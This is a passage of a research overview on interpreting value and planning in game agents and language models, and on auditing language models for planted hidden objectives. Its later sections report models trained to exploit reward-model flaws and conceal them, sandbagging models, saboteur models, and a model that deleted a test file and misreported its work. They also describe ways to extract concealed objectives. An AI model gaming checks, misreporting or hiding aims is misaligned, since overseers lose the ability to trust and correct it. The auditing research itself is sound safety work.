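The researchers measured the effect by averaging the agent's probability of taking each step on the direct path to a target. In small mazes, this average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have had other cheese circuits that they had not found.

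It is also unclear whether these edits changed what the agent wanted or only what it perceived. The researchers calculated a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activity with cheese in the maze and without it. Subtracting this vector made the agent less likely to go for the cheese, often in the same way as removing the cheese would. The agent may therefore have stopped perceiving the cheese while wanting it as much as before. If the vector represented the strength of a want, we might expect adding it to make the agent seek cheese more strongly, but it did not.

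Mini and colleagues studied the policy rather than the critic, so the maze work answers a different question from the CoinRun work. The CoinRun critic estimated how well things were going, and the researchers had to work out which objects affected the estimate. The maze channels identified an object and its location, but they could be active while the agent was heading for the corner. An auditor with only one of these readings could name the wrong goal. Experiments exposed this by forcing a choice, either by separating the cheese from the corner or by opening the wall.

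### Why actors and critics keep different information

More recent work suggests that the mismatch arises partly because actors and critics do different jobs. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. Suppose each correct decision earns 1 point, there is no discount for delay, and three parts are left. An agent that never makes mistakes will earn 3 points whether the next part is sound or defective. A perfect critic for this agent needs only the number of parts left, while the actor needs only information about whether the next part is defective, so reading the critic would not reveal which parts the agent was going to reject.

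Garcin and colleagues tested this idea on 16 video games. They compared agents whose actor and critic shared most of a network with agents that had a separate network for each. With a common training method, the separate critic carried 41% more information about future reward than the shared network did, but 48% less about which action the agent had taken. The separate actor carried 23% more about the action.

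The separate actor also carried 37% more information about future reward, although nobody had trained it to predict reward. This is probably because the critic influenced how the actor learned, which led the agent into situations that contained more of this information. The actor did not become noticeably better at extracting it. A probe might therefore find value in an actor just because of the situations the agent has encountered. All of these measurements decode information from the networks without intervening on them.

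The separate design also performed better, even against shared networks with four times as many parameters. Developers might therefore separate the two for performance alone. An auditor would then have a self-contained critic to read, but it would probably contain less information about what the system was about to do.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had no explicit model of the game and no built-in planner. It had learned only from reward, but it played as if it planned ahead.

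The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". The labels came from what the agent later did. The probes did far better with the agent's internal activity as input than with only the picture of the board.

Together, the predictions for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The agent seemed to build these routes simultaneously forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and to replace a route when it turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate.

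To test whether the decoded plans guided the agent, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then added the probes' vectors to the agent's activity to favour the long route. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent walked the long way in 90–99% of levels and pushed a box the long way in 56–81%. With random vectors of similar size, it did so in 28–34% and 4–32% of levels, respectively. This is strong evidence that the agent uses something close to what the probes found.

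*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then showed that a very similar agent stores its plans in a form that researchers can read without a probe. Particular channels stand for particular directions, and activity at a square means that the agent or a box will move that way from there. Erasing the memory held in these 59 path channels reduced the agent's success rate by 57.6%, while erasing the memory in the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%.

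They also tried to make the agent choose a different move, using a sample of 10,000 moves, and compared edits to the channels with edits based on probes:

| Plan being edited | Success when editing channels | Success when editing with a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Where boxes will go | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Where the agent will go | 53.2% | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had given some weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. The agent's own path matters only when it isn't pushing a box, which is why the second row is lower. An auditor's probe could predict a system's plans well and still work poorly for changing them.

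This agent also has a critic, but the critic plays no part in choosing a route. The path channels work somewhat like a critic, since targets spread positive activity along a route and obstacles spread negative activity. But their activity doesn't reflect a route's length, even though the agent loses 0.1 points of reward with each step and a longer route should therefore have a lower value.

The agent still prefers short routes because of how it builds them. Suppose, to simplify, that a route grows by one square at each end in every round of processing. A six-square route is complete after three rounds and a ten-square route after five. Once the shorter route is complete, its activity suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two paths. An auditor who looked for a preference for short routes among the agent's values would not find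 one, because the preference results only from short routes being completed sooner.

They suspect that the critic simply counts the active squares in the path channels, but they did not confirm this. If so, its output would show how much work the current plan involved but not which box was going where.

Like the bandit network that learned with its connections frozen, the Sokoban agent keeps its current plan in its activity. But its connections hold the rules for building plans, and the researchers could read many of those rules directly. They found the same main mechanisms in four more networks they trained separately, which is more encouraging for an audit than a successful probe on one network would be.

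### From cheese to abstract wants

The maze and Sokoban networks are unusually easy to inspect because their channels are laid out like the game board. If a channel in the maze network is active in one corner, a researcher can look at that corner of the maze and see the cheese. An AGI's concept of approval or obedience would have no such location, so researchers couldn't check it in the same way.

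Researchers could also remove a coin from an image or move the cheese while leaving everything else alone. It would be much harder to remove a supervisor's approval from a situation without also changing what the supervisor said, what happened next and what the AGI expected. The Sokoban agent soon carried out its plans, which provided labels for the probes. An auditor of an AGI would often lack such labels.

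Even with these advantages, the researchers did not fully explain the agents. Part of the agent's ability to detect buzzsaws remained after the edits, some of the circuits for cheese are still unknown, and Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the Sokoban network's 96 channels. A larger system would probably have more overlapping mechanisms.

One result from CoinRun is somewhat encouraging. Hilton and colleagues trained agents on different numbers of levels, and two researchers judged whether a sample of each agent's features was interpretable. On average, they judged about 20% of the features interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels, and about 84% in agents trained on 100,000. Hilton and colleagues suggest that features become interpretable when training is varied enough that the network has to learn general concepts instead of memorising details, but they call this idea highly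 unproven. The two researchers could also sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, which may have biased their judgments.

If they are right, an AGI with very broad experience might have clearer concepts than a small game agent. But its experience has to vary in the right ways. Hilton and colleagues varied the layout of the levels and found clear features for objects, but features for simple visual patterns and for the game's overall dynamics remained hard to interpret. If an AGI met millions of different tasks in which success and its supervisors' approval always went together, its training would give it no more reason to distinguish the two than the CoinRun agent had to distinguish the coin from the wall.

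Evidence from larger systems is still limited. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) notes that researchers have done relatively little work of this kind on robots. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), most successful explanations of networks come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. Editing a language model's activity can shift broad traits such as truthfulness, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that the results depend heavily on the layer, the strength of the edit and the prompts. It adds that such an edit may suppress visible symptoms without changing the underlying computation.

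The failures in these small agents probably carry over to an AGI better than the successes. If an actor and critic can learn different goals in a game with one coin and one reward, nobody can assume they will agree in a system with thousands of possible aims. Finding the representation of cheese was easy, but that is little evidence of how hard it would be to find a want for approval.

The CoinRun result applies less directly to an AGI that uses its critic to choose plans. When deliberating, such a system would not ignore its critic at the wall, although its habits could still carry it through. A fairer test would be to train a game agent that chooses plans by their estimated value in an environment where two possible goals coincide, and then separate the goals. None of these studies ran such a test.

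## Value neurons in large language models

The designers of the game-playing agents built critics into them. A large language model, which writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, normally runs without a critic. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for something similar in language models that were not designed to have it. They report two small groups of units, which they call value neurons and dopamine neurons.

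Xu and colleagues use "neuron" to mean one position in the list of numbers that a language model keeps as it processes a token. Each layer reads the list and adds to it. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B has 3,584 of these neurons at every layer. Xu and colleagues borrow terms from neuroscience because the numbers predict similar things, but they say this doesn't establish a biological correspondence.

### Training a probe to predict success

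Most of the experiments use Qwen models already trained with rewards for correct answers. The model attempts a problem, and its answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The probe is a separate small network that takes the model's activity at one layer and outputs a single number, V. Training adjusts only the probe.

The probe learns from temporal-difference errors, as the coffee drinker's critic did outside the station:

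during the answer: error = γ × V(next step) − V(this step)
at the end: error = r − V(last step)

The discount factor γ is 0.99999, so delay hardly matters and V is close to the probability that the answer will be right. Suppose V is 0.6 after the model reads a problem, 0.8 after a good first step and 0.3 after a mistake, and the final answer is wrong. The errors are then about +0.2, −0.5 and −0.3.

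This probe is more flexible than the linear probes used on the Sokoban agent. It has a middle layer of 1,024 units and, for Qwen-2.5-7B, more than 3.6 million weights. On MATH500, one of the main test sets, the probe trains on 400 of the 500 mathematics problems and is tested on the other 100. This test shows whether the probe has merely memorised its training problems, but not how much of the calculation it does itself. Xu and colleagues consider the probe simple enough that its predictions reflect information already present in the model.

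### How few units the probe needs

To find the value neurons, the researchers rank the probe's inputs by the total size of the weights leading from each one. They delete the inputs with the smallest totals, leave the other weights unchanged, and test the probe again. The test uses the model's activity after it has read the problem but before it starts writing the answer.

They measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen problem that the model will get right than to a randomly chosen one that it will get wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

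The AUC stayed roughly level, and sometimes rose a little, as the researchers deleted more inputs, even when 99% were gone. Fewer than 1% of the units, or about 36 in Qwen-2.5-7B, were therefore enough to maintain the AUC. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama, Phi and Gemma models, and in tests of coding and following instructions.

The other units may also carry information about value, even though a few are enough for the probe. Five neurons were enough in mice too, although value neurons were spread across every region recorded. The curve would also stay level if hundreds of units held copies of the same information and the probe relied on a few of them. An auditor who wanted to ignore the other 99% of units would first have to delete the value neurons, train a new probe on the rest, and confirm that it fails.

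The predictions made before an answer begins are also modest. The value neurons' AUC averaged 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions, compared with 0.62 for question length, 0.60 for a linear probe on all the units, and 0.52 for the model's own confidence rating. In the smallest model, question length beat the value neurons on both sets. The value neurons' figures come from whichever degree of pruning worked best, which probably inflates them. With 100 held-out problems, chance could easily move an AUC of 0.7 by 0.05.

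Much of the early signal may therefore reflect how hard a question looks. When Xu and colleagues tested the probe at the end of the answer, where the model's reasoning is available too, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

### Setting the value neurons to zero

Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons in one layer of a Qwen model to zero and tested the model on MATH500. Accuracy fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers tested separately, with a low of 1.2% for layer 5. When they set a random 1% of units to zero instead, accuracy averaged 74.6%.

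Factual recall hardly changed. Accuracy on PopQA, a set of factual questions, went from 42.6% to 46.2%, so the intervention had not simply broken the model.

In layer 2, the researchers also compared the value neurons with other units and weights that earlier work had singled out as unusual. Some of the results, as percentages of correct answers, were:

| Set to zero in layer 2 | MATH500 | GSM8K (school maths) | ARC (school science) |
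|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.2 | 93.0 | 82.2 |
| Unusually large activations | 76.0 | 91.6 | 83.0 |
| "Rogue dimensions", which dominate measures of similarity | 65.8 | 81.6 | 79.8 |
| Value neurons | 37.0 | 52.8 | 66.2 |

This is good evidence that the selected units matter for reasoning, but much weaker evidence that they matter because they carry value. Removing a forecast of success might make a model persist with a bad approach or give up on a good one, but it's hard to see why it would make the model fail at almost every problem, including the easy ones. Such broad failure suggests that disabling the units also disrupted something else the model needs.

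The result on factual recall does not rule out the possibility that general damage could look like damage to reasoning, because a fact takes only a few tokens to state and a mathematical solution may take hundreds. Suppose that setting the units to zero spoils 1% of steps, regardless of their content. A one-step answer would survive 99% of the time, but a 150-step answer would survive only 22% of the time (0.99¹⁵⁰).

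Xu and colleagues call their intervention results preliminary and name two possible confounds. The first is that the selected units may overlap with units with unusually large activations. A random 1% of units is a poor control for this because, if a layer had five such units, it would miss all five about 95% of the time. The comparisons in the table help, but they cover only layer 2, and the damage was greatest in layer 5.

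The other confound is that a new probe, trained on new answers from the same model, might select different neurons. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) ranked the neurons that seemed to keep a model stuck repeating itself. Across repeated rankings on the same prompt, the lists of the top 100 neurons overlapped by an average of about 10% in one model and 20% in another. The paper used a different ranking method, so the value neurons may be more stable.

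Xu and colleagues thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication, which they say improved their understanding of the results, but they do not report what she found.

A more informative experiment would slightly raise or lower the units' activity and check whether the model's choices shift in a direction predicted in advance. Monkeys' choices shifted this way when researchers passed a current through the orbitofrontal cortex. Xu and colleagues suggest this general kind of targeted intervention as the next step.

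### Where the units turn up again

An auditor would like to find value neurons once and reuse them. Xu and colleagues therefore checked how often the same positions came up with different datasets. They compared the lists of units found with two datasets by dividing the number of units on both lists by the number on either. In one layer of a 14-billion-parameter model, this ratio exceeded 0.6 for the top 1% of units found with GSM8K and with ARC, so more than three quarters of the units on each list were also on the other.

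Lists from related models overlap less. The researchers compared Qwen-2.5-7B with two models derived from it through different kinds of reward training. For the top 1%, the ratio was about 0.28 between the original and either descendant, and 0.24 between the descendants. These ratios are far above the 0.005 expected by chance, but more than half of the units on the original's list are missing from each descendant's.

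Large activations could explain some of this too, since a unit that is unusually active on one set of problems may be unusually active on all of them. A better test for an auditor is to keep the whole probe and run it on new problems. A probe trained on MATH500 in a Llama model reached an AUC of 0.692 on GSM8K, the best of the methods compared, although question length was close behind at 0.661.

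### The "dopamine neurons"

The second group of units tracks surprise during an answer. In one example, the model starts with low confidence, and unit 1517 in layer 5 peaks when the model finds a key step. In another, the model starts with high confidence, and the same unit dips when the model makes a mistake.

To go beyond examples, Xu and colleagues trained a second probe to predict the change in expected success from one paragraph to the next. The probe again did about as well with a few units as with all of them. But the correlation between predicted and estimated changes averaged only 0.28 across the layers of one model, even at the best of four settings for excluding small changes. The peaks and dips in the examples are much clearer than is typical.

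The signal was still useful. The researchers had three models write four versions of each paragraph and keep the one the probe scored highest. Average accuracy on MATH500 was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for a random choice and 67.3% for the best alternative method.

When they also set the top 20% of value neurons to zero, unit 1517 no longer peaked and dipped in the same places, while setting a random 20% to zero had little effect. They take this as a sign that the two groups are closely related. But zeroing just 1% of the value neurons had severely impaired the smaller model's mathematical ability, so zeroing 20% would probably change the later activity of any important unit.

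In PVLV, dopamine is a teaching signal that changes connections. A language model's connections stay fixed while it writes an answer, so unit 1517 could not teach it in that way. The model might still learn through changes in its activity, as the bandit network did. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025) reported temporal-difference learning of this kind in Llama 3 70B, which learned reinforcement-learning tasks from examples in its prompt. The study used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The learning it reported is a closer parallel to the brain's use of prediction errors than a unit whose activity rises when a proof goes well.

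### A high value with an unwanted aim

Even if all the results above are correct, "value" in these experiments means the chance that an answer will be marked correct, which is not the same as what the model wants.

Suppose that a language model has somehow learned to favour one cloud company, and a user asks it to write a program that stores photographs. The value probe has learned to predict whether programs pass their tests. With invented numbers, the auditor might see these readings:

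| What the model is doing | Chance of passing the tests | Value reading |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the program that the user asked for | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Writing a working program that also makes it costly to leave the favoured company | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Honestly attempting a program that is too hard for it | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The probe is accurate in all three cases. But an auditor who treated its output as a measure of good intentions would approve the second program and worry about the third. The reading also wouldn't show that the model wanted to pass the tests, since the model might pass them only because that is the easiest way to get the user to install the program.

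The researchers choose the reward used to train the probe. If they gave a reward of 1 to every answer longer than 500 words, the same procedure would train a probe to predict long answers, and pruning might well leave a small set of "value neurons" for length. This would not show that the model wanted to write long answers, because temporal-difference training can produce a value estimate for any predictable outcome, whether or not the model is trying to bring it about.

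Many of the original Qwen model's value neurons were in the same positions as those of its descendants, although it had not yet been through the reward training that produced those descendants. This also suggests that the neurons carry knowledge a model can have without that training, such as how hard a problem is and how well a solution is going. Byrnes would call this knowledge part of the world-model.

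In a narrow model that only solves mathematics problems, expected success and wants may roughly coincide, because training on correct answers may make the model want them. But an auditor who relies on this is assuming that training produced the intended want, which is what she is supposed to check.

A forecast of success could still help the auditor indirectly. If a probe trained on honest attempts scored a set of questions at 0.9 and the model then got most of them wrong, she would have reason to ask whether it had failed on purpose. Xu and colleagues suggest comparing internal estimates with visible behaviour to detect models that act differently when someone is evaluating them, but they present this as an untested hypothesis. Their method also needs gradable answers, and they have not tested it on open-ended writing, where many unwanted aims would be easiest to pursue.

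### Reading what a model chooses

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, came closer to reading wants because they took their labels from the model's own choices. They offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks, recorded which task each model chose, and calculated the task scores that best explained its choices. Then they trained a linear probe to predict a task's score from the model's activity as it read the task.

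On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The probe's scores also changed with the model's preferences. When the researchers added a prompt such as "you adore cheese", the scores for tasks about cheese rose along with the model's tendency to choose them. When they told Gemma to play an evil character, the probe switched from scoring harmless tasks higher to scoring harmful ones higher. A comparison probe given only a separate model's encoding of the text did not switch.

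Gilg and colleagues then changed Gemma's activity along the direction the probe had found, adding to it for one task and subtracting from it for the other. The chance that Gemma chose a given task moved from about 1% to about 99%, depending on which task they favoured. A random direction had no effect. This is much better evidence of a signal that drives choice than a collapse in accuracy, because the researchers could push the choice either way.

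The same methods did not produce this effect in Qwen, even though the probe predicted Qwen's preferences more accurately than Gemma's. An auditor could therefore predict a model's preferences very accurately from a direction without being able to show that the direction has any causal effect. Several unrelated directions can also predict the same preferences. The probe's direction also separates true statements from false ones quite well, so a high score might reflect the model's preference or only a statement's truth.

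The readings depend on the character the model is playing. A probe trained on Gemma's default assistant carried over partly to other characters set up by a prompt. But almost nothing carried over in either direction between the default Qwen assistant and a version the researchers had trained to be sadistic. An auditor who fitted her probe to the default assistant might therefore be unable to read the character she most needs to understand. The labels also come from the model's behaviour, so they may mislead if the model chooses differently when it suspects a test.

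Other readouts of "preference" measure what people like. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports that models contain information about people's preferences even before developers fine-tune them, and uses it to label training data. A model can represent which reply a person would prefer without wanting to give it.

Initial results in this area can also shrink a great deal. An earlier version of *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) reported a readout that picked the reply people preferred 95.2% of the time. When Kirin remeasured it on the same model and data, its accuracy was about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The accuracy of a linear probe fell from 84.5% to about 61%.

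*Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) uses "value neuron" in yet another sense, for units that affect how strongly a model's text expresses particular human values. Stronger edits to these units raised the scores for those values, and editing more of them made the text worse. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) found units that support values both when a model expresses them by default and when a prompt asks for them. Activity in a unit for security, for example, could therefore come from the model's own tendencies or from an instruction to sound cautious, which makes it harder for an auditor to interpret.

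### Units found after training and modules built by design

In PVLV, a unit counts as a value unit because of its place in the circuit, so a researcher can predict what silencing it should do. Xu and colleagues instead identify value neurons by choosing an outcome, training a probe to predict it, and selecting the units on which the probe relies most. This shows that the units help predict the outcome, but not what they do in the model. It is therefore hard to predict what silencing them should do, and a large effect could have many explanations. Xu and colleagues also use a single scale, from wrong to right, whereas PVLV has a channel for each kind of reward.

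Searching after training also has advantages, since it works on existing models and isn't limited to rewards listed in advance. For example, PVLV has no channel for cheese, but Gilg and colleagues' probe could follow a new preference for it. A designed module can also have a misleading label, as Byrnes's dishonesty assessor would if it learned to predict getting caught instead of dishonesty.

Developers could give language models a designed critic, and some already do during training. Proximal policy optimization, which was used to train one of the two Qwen descendants, normally trains a critic alongside the model, but developers usually discard the critic when training ends. If they kept it, an auditor would not have to search for value neurons or wonder whether a second probe would find different ones. But a critic trained on scores for math answers would still estimate only how likely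 an answer was to be right.

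## A blind audit of a language model with a hidden objective

Today's language models normally run without a value module, so anyone looking for an unwanted aim inside one has to search by other means. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of how well people can do this. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a model a hidden objective, and four teams who did not know the objective tried to find it.

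The objective involved reward models, which companies often use in place of human raters to score a language model's replies during training. If a reward model has flaws, the language model can earn high scores with replies that people don't want. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the researchers taught a version of Claude about fictional flaws of this kind, 52 in all. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate in them, whether or not it suited the dish. They trained this version of Claude to put high scores ahead of what people want, and to hide this when questioned.

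Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, following the same three stages. They first trained it on made-up documents describing the 52 flaws, then trained it to exploit those flaws, and finally trained it to resist attempts to extract its hidden objective.

Both groups left five of the flaws out of the second stage. A model with only a set of habits should ignore those five, while a model that wants high scores should exploit them too, because it has read that they work. The replica did exploit them, which is fairly good evidence of a goal, although it may have learned something simpler, such as acting out whatever the documents describe.

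### How the teams found it

Three of the four teams could examine the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed despite extensive efforts. VentureBeat doesn't report how long each team took, but Marks told the publication that people spend "a few days" on audits like these.

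The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success does not show which mattered more. The training documents described the flaws in plain language, so a team that found the relevant documents could have read much of the answer in them. An auditor would have no such documents for a want that an AGI picked up through ordinary learning.

The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder and found features that were active when the model was considering its objective, even during innocent requests. But they had trained the autoencoder on the same made-up documents, which probably made these features easier to find.

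Questioning could work if the auditor bypassed the assistant character, which had learned to keep the objective secret. The researchers made the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Marks said that the simulated user would sometimes "just totally spill the beans". They also gave the model an unfinished text about a strange assistant and let it complete the explanation. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the original model revealed something about the flaws in 1.2% of samples with the first method and 11.4% with the second. If samples are independent, an auditor would need about 58 samples with the first method for an even chance of at least one revealing answer, and about six with the second.

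Neither method worked on the replica once it had finished its training. Sheshadri and colleagues then tried a standard autoencoder that had not been trained on the made-up documents. One of the 20 features most active at the marker that opens the model's turn was also active wherever the model exploited a flaw, such as when it added needless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote. In the original Llama, though, the same feature responds mainly to technical text, including chemistry. The researchers knew the list of flaws, so they could see what the film recommendations and the decimals had in common. They are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that did not know the list.

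Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gives better evidence about which tools mattered, because an AI agent can play the same game many times without remembering the answer. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on early guesses. The rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to finding the objective. The researchers had used this game to develop the agents, so agents may succeed less often on a new model.

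### AuditBench

The blind audit was a small test because it covered only one model with one hidden objective. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one model secretly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another tries to make users emotionally attached to it.

Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from conversations demonstrating it. All of them then learned not to confess to it. Some only imitated replies that concealed the behaviour, while others were also penalised for replies that revealed it.

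The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, which succeeded if any guess was correct. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most effective additional tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts, without looking inside the audited model. The best of these had the audited model continue raw text and raised the success rate to 58.0%.

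Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five tools that read or changed the model's internal activity. Their average effect depended on how the audited model had been trained:

| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Success with internal tools, compared with conversation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | 46.9%, up from 40.2% |
| Demonstrations | Imitation | About the same, near 34% |
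| Documents | Imitation and penalties | 3.5 points lower |
| Demonstrations | Imitation and penalties | 3.8 points lower |

Internal tools therefore helped the agent with the easiest models and slightly hindered it with the hardest. The averages include one tool that did harm in every case, which pushed the model's activity in a direction associated with honesty. The model then often confessed to faults it did not have, so the agent followed false leads and the overall success rate fell to 22.3%. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activity, did better than conversation alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

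The individual cases are more informative than the averages. One group of models was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when specific legislation came up. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features for regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. In another case, the hidden behaviour was writing programs that cheat on their tests. The autoencoder pointed to something closely related, the format of programming-contest problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never found the cheating.

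No internal tool helped the agent audit a model that only praised Anthropic's researchers but treated everyone else normally. The autoencoder and the activation oracles were applied to the model's response to 50 generic prompts, most or all of which probably didn't trigger the behaviour. The agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts when it made the model write the users' messages. Some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic, which suggested what to test.

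Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the general problem that a tool can produce the right evidence without helping the auditor reach the right answer. They think the gap may narrow as agents improve, and Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model. AuditBench gives its agent no training data to search, so its results do not contradict the success of the three teams in 2025.

False alarms were a problem for human auditors too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors tried to detect models that deliberately underperformed but classified only one of five correctly. Their internal probes for deception identified one such model but also reacted to unrelated behaviour, which made the results hard to trust.

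### Behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three tools for examining a model's internals on odd behaviors that had arisen in ordinary training. One of these behaviors involved a short function with inputs named "max" and "min". Google's Gemma model misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", so the names had caused most of the errors.

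They collected many cases like this and asked a second AI, the auditor, to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. The auditor could read the conversation and, in some trials, also use activation oracles, a sparse autoencoder or a tool that describes a model's activity in words. All three had helped in earlier games with planted behaviour, but here none improved the predictions, even when the auditor was much stronger than Haiku 4.5.

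The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. When changing the prompt did affect the behaviour, the tool that writes descriptions identified that part of the prompt as the cause in only 0.6% of cases. This task differed from finding a secret because the behaviour was already visible in the conversation. But someone auditing an AGI's wants also needs to find causes. She may already know that the AGI keeps asking for more computers, and want to know what it wants them for.

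### Internal readings in system cards

Companies have started to include internal readings in system cards, their published reports on new models. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes several. Anthropic checked whether the model privately recognised its test scenarios as tests, mainly with a tool that turns the model's internal activity into short descriptions. The researchers first removed conversations that openly mentioned testing. Of the model's remaining turns, 7.6% showed some awareness of being evaluated, mostly without the model mentioning it in its text. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. Only seven of about 2,700 turns of real work inside the company showed the same sign.

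A separate probe for awareness of being tested was noisy and agreed only weakly with the descriptions. The researchers also suppressed activity related to this awareness in an early version of the model to see whether its behaviour changed. The model became moderately more willing to cooperate with misuse, but its tendencies towards deception and power-seeking changed little. Its good behaviour in tests seems to have depended slightly on recognising that it was being tested, at least in that version.

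Two cases from training are closer to the planted objective, because the model seemed to be thinking about whoever would score its work. In one, it was told not to use macros, but it used them anyway and added a line to its program saying it had not. The internal descriptions included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". In the other, it had to make failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The model never mentioned grading in its text, but the internal descriptions referred to a grader at about a tenth of the tokens.

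A sparse autoencoder only partly confirmed this. It showed a feature for knowingly breaking rules as the model deleted the file, but no feature for thinking about graders. Anthropic suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned one. The two incidents show that internal readings can reveal a motive that the model's text leaves out, but they do not establish a lasting want. The researchers also did not test whether the hidden reasoning affected what the model did.

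Anthropic continued this work in later system cards, reporting in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. An outside critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, argues that the Opus card underestimates the model's awareness of testing. It also argues that the card's AI evaluators come largely from the same family as the model they judge, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

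Much of an audit before release is still behavioural. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested behavioural auditing on three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who reviewed the results identified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but the clear cases disappeared when it averaged them with thousands of others. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their sabotage, so the result is weak evidence about whether an audit would catch a model that hides its aims.

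### Why planted objectives may be easier to find

In each of these games the experimenters know the answer, so they can score the auditors. In a real audit nobody knows the answer, so if the auditors find nothing, there may be nothing to find or they may have missed it. Real auditors also don't know when to stop, whereas the 2025 teams knew they were playing a game with something to find.

Planting an objective may also leave a neater trace than ordinary training would. The AuditBench models learned their behaviours through a small add-on that could change each weight matrix along at most 64 directions, out of the thousands available. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* takes advantage of this by subtracting the original model's weights from the altered model's. The difference can be written as a sum of simple patterns, from largest to smallest:

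W(altered) − W(original) = pattern 1 + pattern 2 + pattern 3 + …

The method keeps only the largest pattern, which is enough to isolate planted behaviours. An auditor could not easily isolate a want that an AGI had developed gradually while learning everything else. She would have no version of the AGI that was identical except for the want, and any two versions would also differ in a great deal of unrelated learning.

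The method used to plant an objective also affects how readily the model states it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how often models stated their planted bias and how often auditors found it by questioning. A high success rate may therefore reflect a model that readily states its bias more than a good auditing method. Some objectives that arise naturally could be easier to find than planted ones, for instance if the model reasons about them openly. Nobody knows how the two compare overall, because nobody has a list of the objectives that ordinary training has produced.

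### What a PVLV-style module would have added

If the 2025 model had a value module that scored each reply it considered, the module might give 0.55 to a recipe that follows the user's request and 0.80 to the same recipe with chocolate. An auditor could tell from these scores that the model rated chocolate highly, but not whether it liked chocolate for its own sake, believed that users liked it, or expected a reward model to like it.

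She could separate these explanations with a form of outcome devaluation, telling the model that a new reward model penalizes chocolate and checking whether the score fell. This would be a strong test, but she would think of it only if she already suspected that the model was trying to get high ratings from a reward model, which is what the teams had to discover.

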